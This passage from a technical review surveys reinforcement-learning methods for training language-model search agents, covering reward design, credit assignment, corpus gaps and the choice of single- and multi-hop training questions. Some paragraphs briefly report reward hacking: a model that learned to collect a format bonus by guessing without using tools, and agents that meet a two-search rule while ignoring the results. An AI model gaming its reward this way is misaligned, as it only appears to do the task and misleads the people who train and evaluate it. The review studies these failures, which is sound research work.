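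Keeping hard questions exposed a flaw in the GRPO formula. The reward in this stage came from a language model that scored answers from 0 to 1 and sometimes gave the same answer different scores. Suppose that 15 rollouts score 0 and one scores 0.1, perhaps by mistake. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that one rollout an advantage of 3.75, the same as for a perfect score of 1. Chang and colleagues therefore dropped the division and used only the difference from the mean. The agent trained without the division scored higher at every matched test (55.8 to 64.8, against 49.7 to 58.7). This problem doesn't arise in the same way with a strict 0-or-1 reward, because every success gets the full score. However, a faulty reference answer can still cause a wrong answer to be counted as a success.

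The search stage raised the model's score from 34.2 to 37.2 on BrowseComp and from 48.6 to 54.0 on Seal-0, another search benchmark. These gains come from the questions, the reward and the algorithm together, so they don't isolate the effect of the filter.

A filter applied once before training also goes out of date as the model improves. Chang and colleagues instead filtered continuously in an earlier stage that trained reasoning without search. They sampled four times as many questions as they needed, and at each step kept only the groups whose average reward was above 0 and no higher than 0.8. As the model improved, questions that had been too hard entered this range and questions it had mastered dropped out. A training set of only one-document questions would eventually run low on usable questions under such a filter, because it has no harder ones to add.

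### Right answers that mislead the training

All these methods assume that the reward separates good rollouts from bad ones. That assumption fails when a question has several valid answers but the benchmark lists only one, because an agent that finds another in a reliable document receives a reward of 0. GRPO would then discourage that good rollout and encourage one in the same group that happened to match the listed answer.

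*A²Search* (2025), a training method for ambiguous questions, finds valid answers missing from the references before training. It collects answers from many sampled rollouts, keeps the alternatives that the retrieved evidence supports, and adds them to the references. The agent may then give more than one answer, and its reward is an F1 score over whole answers, which rewards finding valid answers and penalizes adding wrong ones. The method needs no human labels, which makes it practical for datasets such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where each hop can add ambiguity.

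One-document questions have the same problem when the builder has looked at only one document. In the Enron set, the reference answer to a question about the date of a public meeting in San Diego is 12 September 2000. According to another question, the meeting had been moved from 15 September. An agent that found only an older email would presumably answer 15 September, with a real source to support it. The set includes a date on which the user is supposed to be asking, but the agent can use it to determine which answer is current only if it also finds the later email.

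Memory is a harder problem because the agent gets the same reward for recalling a correct answer as for looking it up. Jin and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the same questions without search. It reached an exact match of 0.297 on Natural Questions and 0.242 on HotpotQA, more than half the search agent's scores of 0.480 and 0.433. If some rollouts in a group recall the answer while others search for it and misread a passage, training pushes the agent away from searching.

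Chang and colleagues tried to prevent this through the reward as well as the choice of questions. Their agent earned a positive reward only if it had made at least two successful tool calls. They had once given a small bonus for putting the final answer in the right format, but removed it when the model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without using any tools. They acknowledge that an agent can still satisfy the two-call rule by running two searches, ignoring the results and answering from memory.

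A model is less likely to answer questions about private documents from memory. It is unlikely to remember one Enron employee's hotel confirmation number, for example, even though the emails have long been public and may have been in its training data. Most of the single-hop training sets use questions about Wikipedia, which a model can more easily answer from memory.

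## Giving credit to individual searches in multi-hop training

When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every search in a rollout the same credit, whether or not it helped. On the Namibian question, an agent might find Sam Nujoma with its first search, then look up his childhood instead of his successor and answer wrongly. The reward is 0, so training can make both queries less likely.

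Suppose the agent attempts this question five times. Three rollouts find Nujoma with the same first query, but only one goes on to the right answer. As before, one success in five gives the successful rollout an advantage of 2 and the other four −0.5 each. The good first query receives advantages of 2, −0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1, so training still favours it overall. If all five rollouts had used that query, the advantages would have summed to zero. The credit problem is that the reward for a good early search depends on what the agent does after it.

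### How often training penalises a good search

Wrongly penalised searches are common. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had no labels for individual searches, so they counted a penalised search as probably correct if every document it returned also appeared in a successful rollout for the same question. By this rule, 43.97% of a seven-billion-parameter model's penalised searches were probably correct. The problem was worse for early searches, which are followed by more steps that could go wrong.

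The rule usually identifies helpful searches, but it makes mistakes. The team judged 89 of 100 searches that met the rule to be helpful, and a language model rated 83% helpful in a separate sample. The language model also rated 17% of searches that shared no documents with a successful rollout as helpful. If these rates hold for penalised searches, more than a third of the penalised searches both met the rule and were helpful.

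Wu and colleagues' remedy, CalibAdv, reduces the penalty on a search in proportion to the share of its documents that appear in successful rollouts. If two of three documents do, a penalty of −0.5 becomes about −0.17. Adding this step raised average token F1 on the seven usual benchmarks from 52.63 to 56.25, and the complete method reached 56.70. But halving the penalty on every search gave 55.1. Much of the benefit may therefore come from penalizing searches less, and only part from identifying the good ones.

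### Bad search habits under outcome-only training

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, looked at what agents do after training on exact match alone. They trained models with three and seven billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then searched their rollouts for three habits:

- answering from memory without searching;
- sending the same query more than once;
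- sending an invalid search, such as a blank query or one with a broken text marker.

The smaller agent showed at least one habit in 23.36% of its rollouts. In those rollouts, the retrieved text contained the answer 43% of the time, compared with 64% in the rest. For the larger agent, the figures were 37% and 68%. Hard questions may explain some of this gap, since an agent is more likely to repeat itself on them.

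The habits also explain only a minority of failed retrievals. Among rollouts that never retrieved the answer, the smaller agent showed one of these habits in a third and the larger agent in a fifth. In the rest, the agent sent valid, distinct queries that missed the answer.

Wang and colleagues' method, DeSA, trains in two stages. The first rewards a rollout if any retrieved text contains a reference answer, and the second rewards exact match. For the three-billion-parameter model, the share of rollouts with a bad habit fell to 14.60% after the first stage and 6.96% after the second. Average exact match on the seven benchmarks was 36.3%, compared with 33.6% for outcome-only training. The second stage rewarded only the final answer, so outcome rewards can also reduce bad habits, at least once an agent has learned to search reasonably well.

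Rewarding both goals at once worked less well, averaging 35.0%. When the first stage ran past about 50 steps, exact match dropped abruptly, even though the agent kept getting better at retrieving the answer. The first-stage reward ignores the bridge entity, so a rollout on the Namibian question earns the reward by retrieving Pohamba's name. DeSA still gives every search in the rollout the same credit.

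### What the process rewards measure

Other methods try to tell good searches from bad ones more directly. According to Wu and colleagues, StepSearch needs reference queries for the intermediate steps and rewards an agent's queries for sharing words with them. It also scores the retrieved text by its similarity to the annotated evidence. A search that finds Nujoma can therefore earn a reward even if the final answer is wrong. But similar wording doesn't guarantee the right fact, so a passage about another Namibian politician might score well.

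DAVID-GRPO instead checks which supporting documents the agent has found. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, define coverage as

coverage = (supporting documents retrieved) / (all supporting documents),

counting every search in the rollout. The total reward is half coverage and half the score for the answer. The failed Namibian rollout found one of two documents, so it earns 0.25, while a rollout that found neither earns 0.

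That reward still applies to the whole rollout, but DAVID-GRPO also reuses the good search. If no rollout in a group earns full marks, the method cuts the best one off after the last search that found a new supporting document and has the agent continue from there. In the example, the agent would keep the passage about Nujoma and try again to find his successor.

The remaining methods do without annotated documents. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, give the formulas for three of them. IGPO measures how much each search changes the model's own probability of producing the reference answer. If *p*ₜ is that probability after search *t*, the reward for the search is

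*r*ₜ = log *p*ₜ − log *p*ₜ₋₁.

Suppose finding Nujoma raises the model's probability for "Hifikepunye Pohamba" from 0.02 to 0.10. The first search then receives a credit of log 5, or about 1.6. If the second search leaves the probability unchanged, it receives no credit. The method depends on the model's probability for the correct answer rising when a search makes progress, and a weak model's probability for Pohamba might not rise after it reads about Nujoma.

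Tree-GRPO picks random points in existing rollouts, has the agent continue from each point again, and compares the resulting branches. For example, the agent might search for Nujoma's successor in one branch and answer correctly, but search for his childhood in another and answer incorrectly. The first search cannot explain the difference because both branches share it. So although only final answers are scored, the comparison helps evaluate the second search.

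*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TriGRPO, which uses earlier successes to choose where to branch. When a rollout reaches a state that a successful rollout on the same question reached, the method starts a branch there with the successful rollout's next action. The agent then continues on its own, and the branch's credit is its reward minus the original rollout's. TriGRPO also compares ordinary rollouts with past results on the same and related tasks, so a group in which every attempt fails still affects training.

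GiGPO finds steps in different rollouts where the agent had reached nearly the same state, such as having just read about Nujoma, and compares what the agent did next. This requires no extra branches. An action scores well if it led to more reward than the alternatives. GiGPO also discounts rewards that arrive many steps later, which encourages the agent to finish quickly.

### Gains on multi-hop questions

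Process rewards have produced some of their largest gains in small models. Han and colleagues used DAVID-GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards, with only 144 rollouts per update. The model averaged an exact-match score of 22.6 on six multi-hop benchmarks, compared with 11.9 for the best of three other methods with the same budget. It ran 3.1 searches per question, while models trained with the other methods ran between zero and 1.1.

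Han and colleagues call the failure of other methods "retrieval collapse". A weak agent seldom finds all the evidence, so it gets little reward for searching and starts answering from memory instead. In their ablation, the full method scored 22.0, compared with 20.0 without the continuation step and 16.5 with only the final reward.

All three versions began with four example rollouts from an expert. Without these examples, the agent scored zero on every benchmark, even with the coverage reward. A reward for retrieving documents can't help much if the agent never retrieves any. DAVID-GRPO's advantage was also smaller with a seven-billion-parameter model, where it scored 37.3 and the best alternative scored 33.5.

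The table compares TriGRPO's results on four multi-hop and three single-hop benchmarks, using the average percentage of correct answers for each group.

| Model size | Questions | GRPO | TriGRPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Multi-hop | 11.3 | 26.6 | 15.3 |
| 1.5 billion | Single-hop | 43.3 | 49.6 | 6.3 |
| 3 billion | Multi-hop | 31.8 | 38.3 | 6.5 |
| 3 billion | Single-hop | 48.3 | 52.1 | 3.8 |

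The gains were about twice as large on multi-hop questions as on single-hop ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agent already succeeding often enough on single-hop questions to learn without help. Their explanation is consistent with how group rewards are calculated, but they tested the method's parts separately only in a text-based game about household tasks, so we can't tell which part produced the gains on search questions.

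The 15.3-point gain is also measured against a weak baseline. GRPO's four multi-hop scores at that size are identical to those that Han and colleagues quote from the Tree-GRPO paper. In that paper's training log, the GRPO agent ended with no valid searches. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing an agent that searches with one that had stopped searching. The 6.5-point gain at three billion parameters is probably a better guide to what TriGRPO adds to a working agent.

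*S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) also rewards document retrieval, by averaging exact match with the share of supporting documents found. It adds synthetic questions of medium difficulty as well. Without those questions, exact match on MuSiQue still rose from 25.4% to 31.7%, but that version also included changes to stabilise training, so the reward may not account for the whole gain.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on the same 14,000 questions, with the same training budget, under each condition. They built the questions from Wikipedia passages and recorded which passages answered each sub-question, so they could tell when a search had found something new.

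| Reward | Average token F1, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 51.25 |
| Coverage added to the reward for the whole rollout | 52.64 |
| Coverage credited to searches, but shuffled between rollouts | 52.22 |
| Coverage credited to the search that found the evidence | 54.34 |

Crediting the right search raised the average by 3.09 points, and by 4.81 on multi-hop questions alone. The shuffled version, which gave out the same amounts of credit but often to the wrong searches, lost about two-thirds of the gain, so for this agent the placement of credit mattered as well as the amount.

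Huang and colleagues also tested whether a search should earn credit before the agent has found the facts that lead to it. One question asks for the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174. The agent found the monarch, Naratheinkha, and a passage about King Narathu of the Pagan dynasty, but nothing showing that Narathu was the father. Plain coverage credits two of the three facts, while a stricter version credits only one until the agent finds the missing link. When credit was assigned to individual searches, the stricter version scored lower, at 52.96. Requiring the hops to connect delayed useful feedback in this case, even though it may seem more faithful to multi-hop reasoning.

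The gain came mainly from finding more evidence. On 1,200 held-out questions, average evidence coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, with almost no increase in searches. When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good.

### A controlled comparison of four methods

Zhao, Ding and colleagues found much less benefit from process rewards. They rebuilt outcome-only training, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO in one codebase and used each method to train agents on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The agents could search up to four times. The test set had 4,125 questions from PopQA and four multi-hop benchmarks, and each agent answered every question four times.

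The comparison covered three models and two formats for writing a search. One is Hermes, a structured format that the two instruction-tuned models could already use, and the other uses Search-R1's text markers. The table gives average exact-match scores.

| Model and search format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
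| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

Outcome-only training had the best average in three of the five settings, but it led the runner-up by less than a point in two of them. This is stronger evidence that it is competitive than that it is superior. It came last with Qwen3-8B and the Search-R1 format. Changing that model's search format shifted the outcome-only score by seven points, more than changing the algorithm did when the model and format were held fixed.

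The ranking also depends on ordinary training settings. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the Search-R1 format, Tree-GRPO came first and outcome-only training third when each update used 32 questions. With 64 questions, outcome-only training came first, at 44.93, and Tree-GRPO last, at 38.25.

IGPO's score varied the most, from nearly the best with Qwen3-8B to 29.70 with the base model. Zhao, Ding and colleagues suspect that the base model's probability estimates were too poor to show whether a search had helped.

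They then examined the searches themselves, using another 2,000 questions with known supporting documents. At each step of a trained Qwen3-8B agent's rollout, they had the untrained model write the next query from the same history and compared what the two queries retrieved.

| Training method | Supporting documents found, trained agent | Supporting documents found, untrained model | Results already seen, trained agent | Searches per question |
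|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 2.00 |
| GiGPO | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 1.67 |
| IGPO | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 3.00 |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 2.05 |

After outcome-only training, the agent's individual queries found fewer supporting documents than the untrained model's, as we would expect from the credit problem. However, the trained agent's searches overlapped very little, so it explored more widely. GiGPO clearly improved individual queries, but its agent searched less and its final answers were no better than the outcome-only agent's. IGPO's agent searched the most and often retrieved documents it had already seen.

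Zhao, Ding and colleagues trace these habits to the rewards, so a process reward can replace one bad habit with another. GiGPO's discount favours short rollouts, while IGPO offers a reward at every search, which can outweigh the final reward when the answer is wrong.

### Questions with missing documents

The corpus had the largest effect in the study. Zhao, Ding and colleagues found that 295,331 of the documents annotated in the three training benchmarks were missing from the usual 2018 Wikipedia corpus. Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 lacked at least some of their supporting documents.

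The outcome-only agent answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. It got 831 right in every rollout, and the agent learns nothing from a group of equal rewards. The other 866 had both right and wrong answers, so nearly a tenth of the training questions could reward the agent for something other than finding the intended evidence. The three process-reward methods each had between 698 and 890 questions with mixed results.

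Zhao, Ding and colleagues call the 3,321 questions unanswerable and suspect that the correct answers were mostly guesses from memory. Some of those answers may have had better support, because another passage could state the missing fact and many HotpotQA questions don't need both of their documents. So although the count of missing documents is reliable, the number of guesses is uncertain.

The team added the missing documents and retrained all the agents. The next table gives average exact match for Qwen3-8B with the Hermes format.

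| Method | Original corpus for training and testing | Original for training, repaired for testing | Repaired for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 36.15 | 43.69 | 49.49 |
| GiGPO | 36.86 | 44.11 | 47.23 |
| IGPO | 36.44 | 43.70 | 49.12 |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.76 | 42.57 | 44.63 |

Repairing the corpus for both training and testing raised every method's score by 9 to 13 points, while the best and worst methods on the repaired corpus were less than five points apart. Some of the rise came from test questions becoming answerable. The last two columns exclude that effect by comparing results on the same test corpus, and training on the repaired corpus still added 2 to 6 points.

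On the original corpus, all four methods scored within 1.1 points of each other, and outcome-only training came third instead of first. A study using only this corpus could easily have missed the differences between the methods or ranked them differently.

To check that the missing documents were responsible, the team removed the 3,321 questions and trained on the rest with each corpus. The choice of corpus then made a difference of about one point or less. Every method also scored at least 1.4 points higher than it had after training on all 9,000 questions with the original corpus. This improvement came despite dropping more than a third of the training data, which suggests that the questions with missing documents had been harming training.

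### Larger search budgets

Process rewards might help more in longer rollouts. Zhao, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 searches and tested each agent under all four limits. Allowing an agent more searches in testing than in training never raised its score by more than about half a point.

Raising both limits made most agents worse. As the limits rose from 4 to 32, the outcome-only agent's score fell from 49.49 to 43.25, GiGPO's from 47.23 to 42.29 and IGPO's from 49.12 to 44.89, while Tree-GRPO's stayed near 44. The outcome-only agent learned to search more, from 1.7 times per question to 5.4, but the extra searches didn't improve its answers. It also came to depend on them, scoring only 22.12 when its limit was cut from 32 back to 4 for testing.

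Zhao, Ding and colleagues estimate that eight searches are almost always enough for the benchmark questions in this experiment, so a budget of 32 offers little benefit. The result probably doesn't apply to BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-5 averaged more than 20 searches per question.

### Why the studies disagree

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than their main results suggest, partly because they test different kinds of process reward. The three process methods in the controlled comparison infer which searches were good from the model's probabilities or from how rollouts ended, without using annotated supporting documents. DAVID-GRPO and Huang and colleagues' method base their rewards on documents the agent is known to need. Outcome-only training can therefore perform as well as training with inferred rewards but worse than training with rewards based on known evidence.

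The agents also started from different levels of ability. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with few rollouts may hardly ever succeed by searching, so the final reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. The seven- and eight-billion-parameter models in the controlled study succeeded more often. DAVID-GRPO's lead over the next-best method shrank from 10.7 points to 3.8 as the model grew, which fits this explanation.

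Knowing which search found the evidence can help even when the final reward already separates good rollouts from bad ones, so rare success can't be the whole explanation. When Huang and colleagues gave search credit only in groups where the final scores differed, the agent kept most of its gain. It lost most of the gain when they gave credit only in groups with equal scores.

Unstable training accounts for some of the other disagreement. Using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Wu and colleagues found that Tree-GRPO averaged 52.47 F1 and outcome-only training 49.15, with StepSearch and GiGPO slightly below outcome-only training. In the controlled study, which used a base model of the same family and size, Tree-GRPO scored five points lower than outcome-only training. But Wu and colleagues' outcome-only run collapsed into garbled text after 58 of 205 steps, so they scored an earlier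 checkpoint. Tree-GRPO lasted 147 steps, so its advantage may have come from longer training rather than more accurate credit assignment.

Huang and colleagues and Han and colleagues built their training questions from passages in the corpus, so the evidence was available to retrieve. When documents are missing from the corpus, a model can still earn full exact-match reward with a lucky guess, but it can't earn full coverage reward that way. Some of the reported benefit of retrieval rewards on the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, including in Wang and colleagues' results, could therefore come from discouraging such guesses. Testing a coverage reward on the repaired corpus, with both small and large models, would separate the effect of discouraging guesses from the effect of better credit for individual searches.

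## What agents learn from single-hop, multi-hop and mixed questions

The studies of process rewards mostly varied the reward and kept the training questions fixed. Other experiments show more clearly what agents learn from each kind of question, because they vary the questions and keep the training method fixed.

### One kind of question or both

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*. Their agent, MultiSearch, sends three queries at a time and writes down the useful parts of the results. They trained three versions of it from a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one on Natural Questions, one on HotpotQA and one on both. The table gives each version's average exact match on the seven usual benchmarks, with an untrained model of the same size for comparison.

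| Training questions | Three single-hop benchmarks | Four multi-hop benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained, one search) | 0.426 | 0.152 | 0.270 |
| Natural Questions | 0.499 | 0.197 | 0.327 |
| HotpotQA | 0.454 | 0.314 | 0.374 |
| Both | 0.510 | 0.347 | 0.416 |

Liu and colleagues print the last multi-hop average as 0.371, which appears to be a mistake. The four scores being averaged are 0.420, 0.412, 0.183 and 0.371, and their mean is 0.347. The printed figure probably repeats the last score, which is for Bamboogle. The overall average of 0.416 is consistent with 0.347.

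Skills transferred better from multi-hop to single-hop questions than the other way round. Training on HotpotQA instead of Natural Questions lowered scores on the single-hop benchmarks by 4.5 points, while training on Natural Questions instead of HotpotQA lowered scores on the multi-hop ones by 11.7 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent trained on Natural Questions scored 0.206, below the untrained model's 0.226.

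This is likely because answering a multi-hop question involves single-hop searches, so an agent trained on multi-hop questions practises both searching and linking the results, while one trained on Natural Questions gets little practice at linking. HotpotQA also includes many questions that can be answered from one document, so an agent trained on it alone still sees both kinds of question.

Familiarity with a dataset explains some of these differences, but not all. The agent trained on Natural Questions led by 7.5 points on that benchmark's test questions, but it also led by 5.3 points on PopQA, which neither agent had trained on. The agent trained on HotpotQA led by 8.9 points on HotpotQA and by even more on two benchmarks that were new to both agents, 2WikiMultiHopQA (13.9 points) and Bamboogle (16.4).

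The agent trained on both sets beat each specialist on its own benchmark, scoring 0.470 against 0.459 on Natural Questions and 0.420 against 0.395 on HotpotQA. The gain may come from having more distinct questions rather than from mixing the two kinds. Judging by the paper's training settings, an agent works through 102,000 to 154,000 questions. Natural Questions has about 79,000 training questions and HotpotQA about 90,000, so an agent trained on either set alone would see some questions again, but the two sets together have enough to avoid repeats. A comparison with equal numbers of distinct questions would separate the two explanations.

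### Training only on multi-hop questions

Some training recipes leave out single-hop questions. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Before training, they counted how many attempts a model needed to answer each question correctly and dropped those that took fewer than ten.

Hard questions alone did not always make a model search. Song and colleagues began with a short training stage on 350 other questions, in which the agent earned rewards for searching and for using the right format, regardless of its answer. When they skipped this stage with a Llama model, it stopped searching and answered everything from memory.

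They also compared the two sources of questions, using the share of answers that contained the reference answer.

| Training questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.2 | 54.3 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.5 | 47.5 | 32.8 | 43.6 |
| Both | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The agent trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA earned higher rewards in training than the one trained on HotpotQA, but it did worse even on 2WikiMultiHopQA's test questions. Song and colleagues suspect that the questions are too alike and that the agent overfitted to them. That would fit with how the dataset was made, since its questions were generated from templates. Agents can therefore learn very different things from two datasets with the same number of hops.

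Difficulty had a smaller effect. When Song and colleagues replaced the questions that took more than 20 attempts with ones that took 10 to 20, the agent searched less and its average fell from 60.8 to 58.8.

*ReSearch* (2025) trained agents only on MuSiQue, and they also improved on other multi-hop benchmarks. Neither of these studies shows what happens to single-hop performance. Jayadas and colleagues trained a small agent only on MuSiQue, and its average rose on the seven usual benchmarks. Three of those are single-hop, so the result gives some indication.

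The controlled comparison by Zhao, Ding and colleagues also used only multi-hop training questions but included the single-hop PopQA among its tests. A seven-billion-parameter base model trained with IGPO, the method that rewards each search for making the right answer more probable, ended up averaging one search per question. It scored 43.27 on PopQA, the best of the four methods with that model, but only 6.90 on the multi-hop MuSiQue, compared with 25.20 for outcome-only training. Training on multi-hop questions had not taught this agent to make a second search, and its PopQA score did not reveal this failure.

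### How many hops to include

*Dr. Free* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes training questions for a search agent. The paper compares different proportions of one-, two-, three- and four-hop examples in the question writer's training data. The table gives the resulting agents' average exact match.

| Ratio of examples, from one hop upwards | Single-hop benchmarks | Multi-hop benchmarks | All seven |
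|---|---|---|---|
| 4:3:2 | 0.452 | 0.276 | 0.351 |
| 1:1:1 | 0.456 | 0.315 | 0.375 |
| 1:1:1:1 | 0.450 | 0.274 | 0.349 |

Reducing the share of single-hop examples from four-ninths to a third raised the multi-hop average by 3.9 points without hurting single-hop performance. Adding four-hop examples cancelled the gain. *Dr. Free* suggests that longer generated questions are less reliable.

Human checks of another generated dataset support that explanation. In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) built questions for agents that search the web to answer questions about images. They started with an existing question about an image, then repeatedly added a question about the previous answer, up to four hops. Annotators confirmed 89.4% of the answers to individual hops. If errors were independent, about 20% of two-hop chains and 36% of four-hop chains would contain at least one wrong answer.

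Peng and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on different mixtures, for the same number of steps each time. The scores are average accuracy on four image-search benchmarks.

| Training questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.87 |
| Original questions from two image datasets | 45.23 |
| The same, plus four-hop questions | 45.35 |
| The same, plus two-, three- and four-hop questions | 46.24 |
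| All five image datasets, with two-, three- and four-hop questions | 49.52 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that four-hop questions are too hard for the agent unless it also trains on shorter ones. But the agent may also have seen too few multi-hop questions. By their counts, four-hop questions made up only about 19% of the first mixture, while the second was about 42% multi-hop. The largest gain after the original questions came with the three extra image datasets, which fits Song and colleagues' finding about variety. That change also increased the multi-hop share to about 60%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from variety or from more multi-hop questions.

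Training on the full mixture also made the agent search more. The average number of steps rose from 2.27 to 4.28, and 32% of rollouts used all six steps allowed. The agent ran a web search in 99% of test cases, up from 72%. More searching probably helped on benchmarks this hard, but the increase doesn't show that the agent could recognise an easy question and stop early.

### Training in fictional worlds

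Agents can learn to search without seeing any real facts in training. Kabra and colleagues used rules to generate fictional people connected by family and friendship, with a short article about each. The questions involve chains of up to seven relationships. For example, "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice" has three. No language model writes the articles or questions, and a program works out every answer.

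Kabra and colleagues trained four small models on about 55,000 of these questions, using Jin and colleagues' recipe with GRPO. Training raised the token F1 of the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent from 40.1 to 60.9 on HotpotQA and from 21.9 to 39.4 on MuSiQue. The agent can't have learned facts about Wikipedia's subjects from the fictional articles, so the gain must come from how it searches, reads and answers. Some of the gain may come from using the search format more correctly, since untrained models often get it wrong.

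Kabra and colleagues also trained the same models on 55,000 real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the three-billion-parameter Qwen agent averaged 56.7 after training on the real data and 52.2 after training on the fictional data. On benchmarks based on newer versions of Wikipedia, this model did better after training on the fictional data.

Training on real questions may also encourage a model to rely on memory. In SynthWorlds, which asks the same questions about real and invented names, the untrained Qwen model scored about 8 points higher on the real names. The gap widened to 11 points after training on real questions and disappeared after training on fictional ones. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, however, the gap was 7.0 points before fictional training and 8.4 after it, a difference small enough to be noise.

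Agents improved most on real comparison questions when half of their fictional training questions compared two people, such as by asking who was older. On other real questions, they improved most when trained on plain chains of links. Practice at following a chain therefore does not fully replace practice at comparing the results of two chains.

The two Qwen agents also learned to increase their searches roughly in line with the number of hops in a question. They kept doing so in new fictional worlds, including one ten times larger. As the number of hops increased, the Llama agent's searches rose and then levelled off, while Phi-4-mini's did not rise.

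This is good evidence that a small agent can adjust how much it searches, but the fictional questions make the adjustment easy. They name every link, so an agent can run one search per link without judging what it still needs to know. Real questions are often less explicit about the hops needed to answer them.

### Search counts on ordinary questions

A May 2026 blog post by one researcher tests whether agents make this adjustment on ordinary questions. The researcher retrained Search-R1-style agents from four Qwen2.5 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions at three and seven billion parameters. Each agent was trained with either PPO or GRPO, on either Natural Questions or HotpotQA, which makes 16 agents, one for each combination. They could search about three times per question. The table gives the average number of searches on six benchmarks.

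| Test questions | Trained on Natural Questions | Trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| TriviaQA | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| PopQA | 1.34 | 1.55 |
| HotpotQA | 1.56 | 1.79 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.88 | 2.11 |
| MuSiQue | 1.86 | 2.15 |

HotpotQA training raised the number of searches by about 0.2 on every benchmark, including the single-hop ones. On average, the agents learned to search a little more in general rather than only on multi-hop questions.

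The increase came entirely from the instruction-following models, all four of which searched more after training on HotpotQA than after training on Natural Questions. One base model searched less after HotpotQA training, and the others searched about as often after training on either dataset.

Model size had more effect on whether an agent adapted its number of searches to the question. All eight seven-billion-parameter agents made about 0.6 to 0.9 more searches on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones. Five of the eight three-billion-parameter agents searched almost exactly once for both types.

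The choice of training questions had little effect on how much more agents searched on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones. The average increase was 0.46 searches after training on Natural Questions and 0.53 after training on HotpotQA. The difference comes from one pair of agents, both made by training the same three-billion-parameter instruction-following model with GRPO. The agent trained on Natural Questions searched once on every question, while the one trained on HotpotQA averaged 1.37 searches on single-hop questions and 1.97 on multi-hop ones.

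Larger agents therefore learned to search more on multi-hop questions even when they had trained only on single-hop ones. They may have noticed that a fact was missing, or just searched again because the first results were poor. The search counts are consistent with both explanations. They also don't closely track the number of hops, since agents trained on Natural Questions searched as often on 2WikiMultiHopQA as on MuSiQue, where some questions have four hops.

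The researcher also told three-billion-parameter agents how many searches they had. Their average number of searches then rose towards two with GRPO and fell towards two with PPO. One PPO agent trained on HotpotQA dropped from 3.98 searches to 1.80, and its average score fell from 0.403 to 0.329. The PPO agent trained on Natural Questions dropped from 3.67 searches to 2.24, but its score did not fall. The extra searches seem to have helped only the HotpotQA agent, though each result comes from a single pair of runs.

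Another test replaced the retriever during training. When every search returned three unrelated passages, three-billion-parameter base models stopped searching within about 150 training steps. When searches returned nothing, the models generally kept searching, and one agent trained on Natural Questions went from about 1.1 searches per question to 3.2. Unrelated passages lowered the reward by misleading the agent, but empty results did not affect it. A reward based only on the outcome gives an agent no reason to avoid searches that are useless but harmless.

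These results need to be replicated because the post lists one run per combination and reports each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same six benchmarks it uses for the results. The choice of checkpoint matters because most runs eventually collapsed, sometimes producing meaningless text that still ended in a correct answer.

Single-hop training doesn't prevent such collapses. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports them in three-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO on Natural Questions. After 140 steps, the first search in about 60% of the wrong rollouts had returned the same documents as in a correct rollout. GRPO was therefore penalising many good first searches, even on questions that usually need only one document.

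### Needless and missing searches

Counting searches doesn't show whether the agent needed them. An agent over-searches when it looks up something it already knows or has already found, and under-searches when it relies on memory or a guess and gets a fact wrong. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors on the four multi-hop benchmarks. It compared two seven-billion-parameter agents: R1-Searcher, which was trained only on multi-hop questions, and Search-R1, which was trained on a mixture of single-hop and multi-hop questions.

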